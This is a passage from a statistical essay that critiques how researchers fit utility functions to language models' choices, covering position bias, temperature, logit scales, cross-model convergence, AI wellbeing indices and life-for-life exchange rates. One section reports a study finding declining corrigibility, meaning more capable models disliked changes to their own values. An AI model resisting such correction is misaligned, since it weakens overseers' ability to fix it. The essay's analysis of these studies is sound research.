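One was position, which Buchanan and Foster measured in the open-weight models by counting how often a model picked the same slot, first or second, in both orders of a pair. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal fitted utility.

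They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. In a logit random-utility model, an extra option may take some of the choices but shouldn't change the odds between the original two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds changed in every model. The order of the two original portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of the preference between them was not. Studies that compare utility gaps rely on that strength.

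Buchanan and Foster score each model on this test with the formula 2/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the change in log-odds, so a score of 1 means no change. Gemma 4 scored worst at 0.12 and Llama 3.1 (8B) scored best at 0.92, which suggests that Llama is much less affected by irrelevant options.

But this score isn't scale-free, because d contains κ. If we treat each average score as a typical case, the added option shifted Gemma's log-odds by about 2.7 and Llama's by 0.16. Dividing by κ converts these shifts into utility, about 1.8 points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. This rough conversion reverses the comparison. The added option changed Llama's valuations more than Gemma's, and Llama scored better because its logits barely respond to anything. Their score for treating identical portfolios equally has the same problem.

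### Changing the temperature

If sampling were the only source of noise, a model's sensitivity (1/s) would equal κ/τ, so doubling the temperature would halve it. Helzner varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation, and in the other, they chose among gambles that paid up to $3 on urns, some with unknown contents. The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among two to four of them. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude.

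| Model and task | Change in sensitivity per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

Helzner detected a decline in both tasks for GPT-4o but in neither for Claude. The Claude results are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36, so it would probably have missed one as steep as GPT-4o's. The probability that GPT-4o's true slope on that task is steeper than Claude's is about 82%.

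GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell much less than κ/τ would predict. On the urn task, its median estimates at the five temperatures were 110, 107, 100, 84 and 52. Sensitivity only halved when the temperature rose fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5. At a temperature of 0 there is no sampling noise, so κ/τ is infinite, but the estimate was 110. Most of the noise in the fit must therefore come from elsewhere. The model may have reacted to the order of the options, or followed preferences that the fitted utilities don't capture. Temperature also affected the written assessments that preceded the final choice, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on the choice.

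For similar reasons, Helzner declines to rank the two models by how rational they are in any absolute sense. A model that reliably maximizes something other than the fitted expected utility gets a low sensitivity, just as a noisy model does. The estimate also depends on the options. Before any choices were collected, the typical spread in expected utility within a question was about 0.19 on the insurance task and 0.11 on the urn task. In a question with two options, a model with a sensitivity of 20 picks the better one 98% of the time if the gap is 0.19 and 90% if it is 0.11. A model could therefore behave equally well on both tasks and still get a higher sensitivity on the urn task.

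The two models also worked from different inputs, since each wrote its own assessments and Helzner's fit used numerical summaries of those texts. He treats even the contrast between GPT-4o and Claude as only suggestive.

Experiments with newer models also show that temperature gives limited control over choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested three open-weight models at temperatures from 0.25 to as high as 2. In a game where each player tries to outguess the other, higher temperatures pushed choices toward an even split. In another task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 75%. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 (31B) picked the one with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, at every temperature Foster retained. If the logit gap is 20, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still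 leaves a gap of 10 noise units, and the model will pick the other letter only about once in 22,000 trials.

Lowering the temperature can also have little effect. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated preferences with those of real people and found that a temperature of 0.2 didn't significantly change how often the two differed. Researchers can no longer run such tests on some proprietary models. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

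### Logits as a common unit

Researchers can read logits directly, so they could reasonably compare logit gaps between models instead of searching for anchors. At a temperature of 1, a logit gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a choice by e, or about 2.7, in every model that answers with a single token. Reading logits also avoids the problem of separation. Unlike a gap in noise units, a logit gap doesn't change when a user adjusts the temperature.

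*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) notes that language models are often well calibrated after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. This means that answers they give with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. If two models are both calibrated, a logit gap of a given size corresponds to the same odds of being right in each.

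However, the size of a model's logits is partly an arbitrary design choice. A developer could halve every logit in the final layer and also halve the default temperature. The probability of every answer would stay the same, but the gaps between logits would be half as large. A comparison based on logits would then imply that all the model's preferences were half as strong.

Fine-tuning can set a model's logit scale, κ. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) toward the same nearly risk-neutral utility function (β = 0.0001), with κ targets of 1, 2 and 4. The trained models had κ values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The first and third models had the same target tradeoff between risk and return, but a given difference in return produced a logit gap about four times as large in the third.

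If strength of preference just means how reliably a model chooses the better option, then the third version does, by definition, care four times as much, and logits at a temperature of 1 are a good measure of this. But "caring more" in this sense only means choosing more consistently. It doesn't show that one model attaches more importance to an outcome than another, which is how people usually understand a comparison of values.

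Ordinary training also changes the scale of logits by different amounts in different models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model* reports that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes models overconfident. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested this by dividing models' saved logits by various temperatures. The models had answered questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Their Yes and No answers stayed the same, because dividing logits by a positive number preserves their order. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of Gemma-31B, which suggests that its original logits were too far apart. Qwen2.5-72B was better calibrated to begin with and changed less. The same logit gap therefore corresponded to different odds of being right in the two models.

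Part of this scaling happens inside the network. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined neurons that have large weights but little direct effect on the differences between logits. They act mainly through LayerNorm, which rescales the network's internal values. When *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the randomness of its predictions, measured by entropy, fell by more than 3%, while its prediction error changed by 0.1%. The effect is small, and GPT-2 is an old model, but a network can evidently adjust its confidence with little change in which tokens it favors.

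A researcher could try to remove these differences by calibrating each model first. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes how to choose a temperature that brings a post-trained model's confidence close to its pre-trained version's. Dividing the logits by this temperature would undo an arbitrary doubling or halving, so calibrated logits are a better candidate for a common unit than raw ones. However, the right temperature depends on the questions, and matching confidence on questions where the two versions give different answers tends to make the post-trained model underconfident.

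Calibration also relies on questions with correct answers, and a choice between a kayak and a car has no correct answer. To compare calibrated logits on such choices, a researcher would have to assume that each model uses the same scale for its preferences as for its factual answers. Buchanan and Foster's results make this doubtful, since κ changed by up to 47% within a single model when only the selection of portfolios changed.

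## Studies that compare fitted utilities across many models

Two surveys from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare utilities fitted to the sampled answers of dozens of models. One finds that the preferences of more capable models are more alike. The other ranks models by how happy they appear to be. Some of the statistics behind these findings don't depend on the unit of utility, but all depend on how consistently the models answer.

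### Decisiveness and convergence in 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, with a separate Gaussian random-utility fit for each model. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and treated higher accuracy as a sign of greater scale. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

More capable models were more decisive. For each pair of outcomes, the paper's confidence score is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%, and average confidence correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.87 across models. Random answers would average 58.8% rather than 50%, because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly, and a simulated model that answered at random scored 58.7%. Higher confidence could mean stronger preferences or less random answers. It could also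 mean less sensitivity to the order of the options, since a model that always answers "A" gets a confidence of 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. They suggest that overlapping pre-training data is a cause. They report the trend across different model families, but three of the six highest-scoring models in their similarity matrix are versions of Llama 3, so some of the agreement among these models may come from sharing a developer.

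The paper does not state how the fitted utilities were normalized, so readers would have to look in the linked code repository to establish the zero and the unit. The only clue is that, for a robustness check, Mazeika and colleagues generated random utilities between −3 and 3 to match the scale of their real results. We would expect about that range from 500 standardized values, but a fit with a fixed noise scale could also produce it. *Extracting utility functions from LLMs*, the blog post that implements their method, standardizes the utilities, but the original code may not have done the same.

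### How a new zero or unit would affect each measure

The missing rule matters for only some of the paper's measures. Suppose we add a constant to one model's utilities or multiply them all by a positive number.

| Measure | Effect of adding a constant | Effect of multiplying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity between two models | changes, unless the utilities are centered first | none |
| Standard deviation between neighboring models | changes | changes |
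| Error against expected utility | none | grows or shrinks in proportion |
| Loss on instrumental value | none | grows or shrinks |
| Correlation with the severity of a preference reversal | none | none |

Cosine similarity treats each model's utilities as an arrow in 500-dimensional space and measures the angle between two arrows. Multiplying a model's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the arrow's direction, but adding a constant does. For example, if two models give three outcomes utilities of −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1, their cosine similarity is −1. Adding 5 to every utility gives 4, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 4, and the similarity rises to 0.95, although the models still have opposite preferences. Centering each list on zero prevents this and makes cosine similarity equal to the ordinary correlation. Mazeika and colleagues use both names for their results, which suggests that they centered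 the utilities.

The second measure groups each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU accuracy. It takes the standard deviation of the five utilities for each outcome, then averages these standard deviations over all outcomes. This average fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.98. The trend looks smooth partly because neighboring groups share most of their models.

If the utilities are standardized, this measure adds little to the first one, because the variance between the five models, averaged over outcomes, equals 1 minus their average correlation. The typical standard deviation is about 0.71 when the average correlation is 0.5 and 0.32 when it is 0.9. If the utilities are in noise units, halving every model's noise scale doubles the standard deviation. Rising consistency would then raise the measure, so the reported fall would be stronger evidence of convergence.

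For the third measure, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well as to their prizes. Suppose $100 has a utility of 2, $0 has a utility of 0 and a lottery with an even chance of each has a utility of 0.8. The lottery's expected utility is 1, so the error is 0.2. Adding 5 to all three utilities leaves the error at 0.2, but multiplying them by 4 raises it to 0.8.

The reported errors range from about 1.0 to 0.3 and fall as MMLU scores rise. With standardized utilities, a model that answered at random would have an average error of about 0.98 on even-chance lotteries, because the lottery's fitted utility would be unrelated to those of its prizes. Part of the decline could therefore come from weaker models answering more randomly, even if all the models value lotteries the same way. If the noise scale were fixed instead, random answers would put every utility near zero and make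 the error small.

The fourth measure tests whether models value some states as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, a man who works hard has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out, while a man who doesn't has a 20% chance of promotion and an 80% chance of burning out. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, the gap between their utilities should be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 times the gap between the utilities of promotion and burnout. The loss measures how far the fitted utilities are from the closest set of values that follows this rule. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the loss, since the values of the final states can shift by the same amount, but multiplying the utilities by a number greater than one increases it.

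A control experiment makes the result more credible than the table might suggest. The loss fell with capability when the probabilities were realistic (a correlation of −0.56 with MMLU), but not when they were unrealistic, such as hard work making promotion less likely (0.13). A change of unit would have affected the loss in both cases. The weaker models could still have the same structure, hidden by random answers.

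The last measure concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept changes to its values. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had flipped. They define the severity of the reversal as the utility gap between the two outcomes, and correlate it with the utility of the future in which the reversal happens. A negative correlation means that the model tends to dislike large reversals more than small ones. The correlation does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. It was lower in more capable models, which they interpret as a decline in corrigibility. But noise pulls correlations toward zero, so a noisy model and a consistent one could have the same attitude to reversals and still get different scores.

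The prompts also don't specify a common starting point, and no choice of zero or unit can fix this. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has been. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the problem and found little distortion in practice, but such differences change individual utilities and so affect all five measures.

### How noise lowers a correlation

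Noise weakens a correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose each fitted utility is the model's true utility plus an estimation error that is unrelated to the true utilities and to the other model's errors. The errors spread out each model's fitted utilities but don't change how much the two models' utilities vary together, so the correlation falls.

The reliability of a list is the share of its variance that comes from the true utilities. If the true utilities have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The observed correlation is then

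r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

The table shows what happens to a true correlation of 0.9.

| Reliability of Model 1 | Reliability of Model 2 | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Correlations between models' fitted utilities don't depend on the units, but they do depend on how consistently the models answer. If newer versions of two models answered more consistently, their measured similarity could rise from 0.60 to 0.86 without any change in what they prefer. Normalization can't correct this, because rescaling a model's utilities rescales their errors too.

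### How much of the convergence could be consistency

For the strongest models, attenuation is probably negligible. If two fits of the same model reflect the same true utilities, the correlation between them is √(reliability₁ × reliability₂). For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, fits of the same model at different temperatures correlate above 0.99, which implies reliabilities of about 0.99. Attenuation matters more if the weaker models' reliabilities are low, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report those reliabilities.

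We can roughly estimate the reliability of the fitted utilities from the design. The fits used 8,965 pairs with 20 answers each, so each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs and 717 answers, enough to average out most of the randomness in sampling. Suppose a model chose between an average outcome and one whose utility was one standard deviation higher, and picked the higher one only 56% of the time. Under the logistic formula, its fitted utilities would still have a reliability of about 0.9.

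Inconsistencies that stay the same from trial to trial are harder to remove. Trhlik and colleagues point out that the fits treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation. But if a model always makes the same odd choice between a kayak and a car, asking again doesn't help, and only comparisons with other outcomes can reduce the error.

If each pair has a fixed disturbance of this kind, drawn independently from a normal distribution, we can estimate the reliability of the fitted utilities from how well they predict held-out choices. An accuracy of 65%, near the bottom of the range in the paper, implies a reliability of about 0.85. GPT-4o's accuracy of 92% implies a reliability of more than 0.99, which agrees with the temperature test. If the true correlation between any two models' utilities were 0.9, the measured correlation would be about 0.77 for two of the weakest models and about 0.90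 for two of the strongest.

On these assumptions, rising consistency could explain an increase of about 0.13, but not an increase from 0.3 to 0.9. The paper shows the correlations as colors rather than numbers, so it is hard to say what share of the convergence rising consistency would explain. The assumptions could also be wrong. If weak models tend to make the same mistakes, such as favoring options with cheerful wording, those errors would raise their correlations instead of lowering them.

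Another result in the paper suggests that attenuation plays a limited role. Mazeika and colleagues rated how much power each outcome would give an AI without the use of force, and correlated these ratings with each model's utilities. The correlations were moderately high and showed almost no trend with capability. If noise had severely weakened the smaller models' correlations, these correlations should also have risen with capability, unless a change in values happened to cancel the effect.

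Rising consistency therefore probably explains some of the convergence but not all of it. Three experiments could separate the two more directly.

The simplest correction is to fit each model twice, using different pairs and different wordings, and take the correlation between the two fits as an estimate of reliability. Repeating identical prompts isn't enough, because a fixed quirk in a model's responses would appear in both fits and count as reliable. Dividing the observed correlation between two models by √(reliability₁ × reliability₂) then estimates their true correlation. For example, an observed 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.60/0.67 = 0.9. If the corrected correlations still rise with capability, more capable models really do have more similar preferences.

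Researchers could also randomly replace some of the strong models' answers until their utilities were as unreliable as those of the weak models. If the strong models still resembled each other more than the weak models did, consistency could not be the whole explanation. Alternatively, researchers could ask the weak models about many more pairs. If attenuation is the cause, the weak models' correlations should rise with more data, while real differences in preference would remain.

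### A zero point for AI wellbeing

Correlations can show whether two models rank outcomes similarly, but not whether either model regards an outcome as good or bad. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues, tries to find the boundary between good and bad outcomes. It studies "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. It takes no position on whether models have conscious experiences.

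*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of the evidence on such states, describes the procedure. Ren and colleagues gave each model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They repeated this for many kinds of text conversation and for images and audio clips. They tested 56 models and fitted Gaussian random-utility models to the answers.

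Like choices between kayaks and cars, these choices don't determine where zero is, so finding it requires more data or another assumption. Williams mentions a technique for locating the zero, but neither Williams nor the Center's own summary describes the steps. Two kinds of data that Ren and colleagues collected show how such a zero could work in principle.

One is choices between bundles of experiences. Suppose the true utility of experiencing both X and Y is the sum of their separate utilities, and every fitted utility f equals the true utility plus an unknown constant d. Then

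f(X) + f(Y) − f(X and Y) = (u_X + d) + (u_Y + d) − (u_X + u_Y + d) = d.

Subtracting d from every fitted utility puts the zero in the right place. An experience is then good if adding it to a bundle makes the bundle better. If X, Y and the bundle have fitted utilities of 3, 4 and 5, then d is 2 and their true utilities are 1, 2 and 3. The method fails if experiences affect each other's value. For example, a second pleasant conversation might add less than the first, and the calculation would then put the zero too high.

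Ratings could give a second estimate of the zero. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate how happy an experience had made them, from 1 to 7, with 4 labeled as neither happy nor unhappy. The estimate would be the fitted utility of experiences rated 4, and it would be more convincing if it matched the estimate from bundles. However, a model trained to sound cheerful might rate mildly bad experiences above 4.

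The exact location of zero matters because many common tasks score close to it. On the Center for AI Safety's scale, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70 and legal work +0.13. Nonsensical input scores −0.04, writing bad news −0.12, playing a girlfriend or boyfriend −0.29, tedious tasks −0.33 and jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) −1.63. If the true zero were 0.35 lower, four of these negative scores would become positive. Jailbreak attempts would still be clearly negative, so the finding that models dislike them is much more reliable than the same finding about tedious tasks.

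The study also reports that its different measures of wellbeing agree more as models grow. Williams gives an average correlation of 0.47 between ratings and fitted utilities across 42 models. Attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by unreliable measurement, could produce the same trend if the measures are more reliable in larger models. If the true correlation were 0.9 in every model, the observed correlation would be 0.45 where both measures had a reliability of 0.5 and 0.86 where both had 0.95. Unless the correlations are corrected for reliability, their increase is weak evidence that larger models have a more unified sense of wellbeing.

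### What a shared zero permits

Suppose we know the zero for two models but have no common unit.

| | Jailbreak attempt | Thanks from a user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | −3 | 3 |

The jailbreak attempt has negative utility for both models, and the message of thanks has positive utility. We can also compare ratios within each model. For Model 1, the negative utility is half the size of the positive one, and for Model 2, the two are the same size. Their sum is therefore positive for Model 1 and zero for Model 2.

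But we can't conclude that a jailbreak attempt is three times as bad for Model 2, because a shared zero, like a single anchor, doesn't fix the unit of each model's scale. The sign of average wellbeing is meaningful for each model, but for the same reason we can't compare its size between models.

The Center for AI Safety's AI Wellbeing Index avoids the problem of scale by counting experiences instead of adding up utilities. It gives every model the same set of interactions and reports the share that are not "confidently negative". It compares a larger and a smaller model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from each of four companies, and the larger models consistently score lower.

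This finding is difficult to interpret because it depends on the word "confidently", which the summary doesn't define. Any threshold based on how certain or consistent a model's answers are will make the comparison depend on consistency again. For example, if an experience counts as confidently negative when the fitted Gaussian puts at least 90% of its probability below zero, the mean must be more than 1.28 standard deviations below zero.

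If two models have the same mean utility for each experience, and these means are normally distributed with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of experiences have a mean utility below zero in both models.

| | Standard deviation of the noise | Confidently negative | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 1 | 4% | 96% |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 21% | 79% |

Model 2 appears much less happy only because its answers are more consistent. The index is scale-free, since multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves it unchanged, but it still mixes wellbeing with consistency. If larger models are more consistent, as they were in the earlier survey, they would look less happy even if their experiences were no worse. The plain share of experiences below zero would be safer to compare. It is the same for both models in this example, though noisy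 estimates can still put experiences near zero on the wrong side.

### Whether the utilities measure pleasure and pain

Even a perfect index of this kind would compare happiness only if the fitted utilities measured it. Williams asks whether the evidence shows functional valence, meaning internal states that do what pleasant and unpleasant feelings do in people and animals, whether or not the states are conscious. He concludes that current studies meet some basic conditions, because they identify internal states that vary in degree, can be positive or negative, and respond systematically to what the model reads. For instance, Ren and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the internal activations of twelve open-weight models. These predicted 82.9% of preferences, almost as many as the 84.6% predicted by utilities fitted directly to the choices.

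Williams argues that ordinary preferences or beliefs would meet these conditions too. A model might judge that a conversation was harmful, or predict what a character called "the Assistant" would say about it, without being in any state that works like displeasure. The question about happiness can't rule this out, because it yields only the model's reports.

The strongest evidence against this reading comes from an experiment in which Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low fitted utility. Williams considers this much closer to a test of valence, but notes that the relationship was far stronger in some models than in others. Models may also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could make them both end the conversation and report being sad. The experiment didn't include an opposite action,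 such as asking for more of a pleasant conversation, or test whether changing the internal state directly would make a model leave.

Williams also distinguishes a utility function that summarizes a model's choices from an internal quantity that produces them. The choice data in *AI Wellbeing* establish only the utility function. He finds better evidence for an internal quantity in a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who located a direction in a model's activations that tracked its preferences between tasks. Pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected, but had no detectable effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left natural choices almost unchanged. Williams adds that even a quantity that drives choices need not be pleasure, since a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling much.

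Comparing an internal quantity like this between models would still require a common unit. Each network has its own activation scale, so a change of a given size to Gemma's activations has no obvious equivalent in Qwen.

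## Exchange rates between outcomes and when they can be compared

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a model values as much as a given amount of another. It compares two goods within a single model, so it doesn't require a unit shared between models. The best-known claims in this field are about exchange rates, including the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

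### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues pick a set of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a set of quantities. Each combination of good and quantity enters the pairwise questions as a separate outcome and gets its own fitted utility. For each good X, they then fit a curve through the utilities of its different quantities N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Since ln 1 = 0, b_X is the utility of one unit. The slope a_X describes how quickly utility grows with quantity. Every tenfold increase adds 2.3a_X, whether from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

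To find how many units of X are worth M units of Y, set the two curves equal and solve for N:

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y, so N = exp((a_Y ln M + b_Y − b_X)/a_X).

For a single unit of Y, this simplifies to N = exp((b_Y − b_X)/a_X). Suppose a model's curves for American and Japanese lives both have a slope of 0.5, and one American life has a utility of 0.85 while one Japanese life has a utility of 2. Then one Japanese life is worth e^(1.15/0.5) = e^2.3, or about ten American lives.

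The exchange rate is the same at every quantity only when the slopes are equal. Suppose one unit of X and one unit of Y have the same utility, but the slope is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. Then one Y is worth one X, but 100 Y are worth 10,000 X. Unequal slopes also make the rate depend on the direction of the calculation. If one unit of Y has 0.5 more utility than one unit of X (b_Y − b_X = 0.5), and the slopes are 0.2 for X and 1 for Y, one Y is worth 12.2 X. But one X is worth 0.61 Y, which implies that one Y is worth only 1.65 X. Mazeika and colleagues say they combine forward and backward comparisons to get a single reciprocal rate, but don't give the formula. A geometric mean would do this, and here it would give 4.5 X per Y.

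Exchange rates are scale-free, and they don't depend on the zero either. Suppose we replace every utility u with cu + d, where c is positive. All the squared errors around a curve are multiplied by c², so the best-fitting curve is still the old one, rescaled and shifted. Its slope is ca_X and its value at one unit is cb_X + d. The exponent in the exchange rate becomes

(ca_Y ln M + cb_Y + d − cb_X − d)/(ca_X) = (a_Y ln M + b_Y − b_X)/a_X.

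Both c and d cancel only if they are the same for the two goods, so the goods' utilities must come from the same fit. If an analyst fitted lives and money separately and standardized each set of utilities, the exchange rate between them would be meaningless.

If the random-utility model holds, changing a language model's noise scale multiplies all its utility gaps in noise units by the same number and leaves every exchange rate unchanged. This is an advantage of exchange rates over raw utility gaps. If one language model has a rate of 10 and another has a rate of 2, a difference in noise scale can't be the whole explanation. But inconsistent answers can affect a rate in other ways.

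### Flat curves and extreme rates

The formula divides by the slope, so a small slope turns a mild preference into a large exchange rate. In this example, two models have the same preference between one Y and one X but respond differently to quantity. Utilities are in noise units.

| | Slope of 1 for both goods | Slope of 0.2 for both goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of one Y minus one X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
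| Picks one Y over one X | 62% | 62% |
| Picks ten X over one X | 91% | 61% |
| Number of X worth one Y | 1.65 | 12.2 |

If X and Y are lives in two countries, both models favor Y equally when the numbers are equal. The second model's exchange rate is as high as twelve to one because its utility barely changes between saving one person and saving ten. That insensitivity to numbers may be more worrying than the model's preference between countries, but a headline could confuse the two by saying that the model values a life in one country twelve times as much as a life in the other.

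Flat curves also make rates less precise. Suppose the estimated difference of 0.5 could be off by 0.1 in either direction. With a slope of 1, the rate would lie between 1.5 and 1.8, and with a slope of 0.2, between 7.4 and 20. An error in the slope would also change the rate, which would be 28 if the true slope were 0.15 instead of 0.2. Very large rates may also lie outside the range of quantities the researchers tested, where they are accurate only if the curve keeps its shape.

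Slopes can also be too steep, because two quantities of the same good are easy to compare, and easy comparisons can inflate fitted gaps. If the slopes were four times too steep, a true exchange rate of 10 would be estimated as 10^(1/4), or about 1.8.

Exchange rates depend on small differences between utilities, so a high correlation between two sets of utilities doesn't show that the rates are stable. Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their prompts and reported strong correlations between the resulting utilities. If two standardized sets have a correlation of 0.99, an outcome's utility typically differs between them by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the gap between two outcomes by about 0.2. A change of 0.2 in the gap would multiply or divide the exchange rate by about 2.7 if it affected every quantity of a good equally and the slope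 of utility against the natural log of quantity were 0.2.

### A filter that depends on the unit

The logarithmic curve doesn't fit every good. Mazeika and colleagues find a very close fit in many cases, and they exclude any good whose mean squared error around the curve exceeds 0.05. Excluding poor fits is sensible, but the threshold depends on the unit of utility, even though the exchange rates do not. Doubling every utility quadruples the squared errors, so a good whose error was 0.02 would now have an error of 0.08 and be excluded.

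If the analyst fixes the noise scale, more consistent models have larger utilities, and more of their goods will tend to fail the test. If the analyst standardizes the utilities instead, adding a nuclear war and a mass extinction to the list of outcomes would compress the utilities of everything else, and some goods that had failed the test would pass.

The filter also doesn't remove the curves most likely to produce extreme rates. Suppose a study uses quantities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The curve for one good has a slope of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.06, and the filter removes it even though it explains about 97% of the variation in the good's utilities. The curve for another has a slope of 0.02 and a squared error of 0.01, and the filter keeps it even though it explains only about 21%. Dividing by that slope of 0.02 turns a utility difference of 0.1 into a rate of 148. The share of variation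 explained is scale-free and would be a better basis for a filter, but analysts should also check the slope.

### Random answers are not a rescaling

The proof that noise cancels applies only to noise that behaves like s in the random-utility model. Suppose instead that a model ignores the options in 20% of trials and picks one at random. An option it would otherwise pick with probability p is now picked with probability 0.8p + 0.1. A log-odds gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73.1%, which becomes 68.5%, or log-odds of 0.78. A gap of 4 corresponds to 98.2%, which becomes 88.6%, or log-odds of 2.05. The ratio between the two gaps falls from 4 to 2.6.

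Large gaps shrink most because the coin flips cap every choice probability at 90%, so no measured gap can exceed 2.2. Position effects distort the ratio in the other direction because they shrink small gaps proportionally more. In the earlier example, where being listed first added 3 to an option's log-odds, pooling the two orders shrank a gap of 1 to 0.20, but it would shrink a gap of 4 only to 1.86.

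To see how this affects an exchange rate, suppose the gap of 1 is between one Y and one X, and the gap of 4 is between ten X and one X. Suppose also that the analyst estimates each gap directly from those choices and assumes a logarithmic curve with the same slope for both goods.

| | One Y minus one X | Ten X minus one X | Ratio of gaps | Number of X worth one Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
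| Original answers | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Noise scale doubled | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 20% coin flips | 0.78 | 2.05 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Position effect, orders pooled | 0.20 | 1.86 | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Random answers can change the exchange rate much more when the curve is flat. If one Y beats one X by 4 and ten X beat one X by only 1, the rate is 10⁴, or 10,000. If the model answers 20% of the questions by coin flip, the rate falls to about 430. So two models with identical preferences can have very different exchange rates if one of them sometimes answers at random.

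Researchers can measure an exchange rate more directly, and avoid much of this distortion, by offering one Y against N units of X and raising N until the model's choices split evenly. At that N, p is 50% whatever the noise scale. It remains 50% if the model flips a coin on 20% of trials, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a constant position effect doesn't change it once the two orders are pooled. Mazeika and colleagues measure patience in a similar way. They offer a model $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and vary the larger sum to estimate the amount at which the model is indifferent.

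Their life comparisons use a general fit to many outcomes, but their algorithm favors pairs with similar utilities, which should limit the distortion. Offering GPT-4o a trade at the published rate would be a useful check. If ten American lives are worth one Japanese life to GPT-4o, it should choose each about half the time. This direct method doesn't help much with flat curves, because the choice probability changes so slowly with N that the crossing point is hard to locate.

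### Ratios of utilities

Some researchers also use "exchange rate" for the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, |μ_A/μ_B|. Rescaling the utilities changes neither this ratio nor the rate from logarithmic curves, but shifting the zero point changes only the ratio.

The ratio of two utilities can also differ greatly from the exchange rate for the same model, and only the exchange rate describes a trade between quantities. Suppose saving one life has a utility of 2.2 in Japan and 2.0 in the United States, and both utility curves have a slope of 0.2 against the natural log of the number of lives saved. The ratio of utilities is 1.1, but saving one life in Japan has the same utility as saving e^(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, lives in the United States.

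A ratio of two utilities is meaningful if the zero point is meaningful. If "no change" has a utility of zero, a ratio of 2 between A's utility and B's means that A is twice as large an improvement on the status quo as B. But when B's utility is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and sensitive to small changes in B's utility. For example, if A has a utility of 2, raising B's utility by 0.2 changes the ratio from 1 to 0.91 when B starts at 2, but from 20 to 6.7 when B starts at 0.1.

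The absolute value also hides changes of sign. If μ_B moves from 0.1 to −0.1, B has gone from slightly good to slightly bad, but |μ_A/μ_B| is 20 in both cases.

### The same model in five deployment contexts

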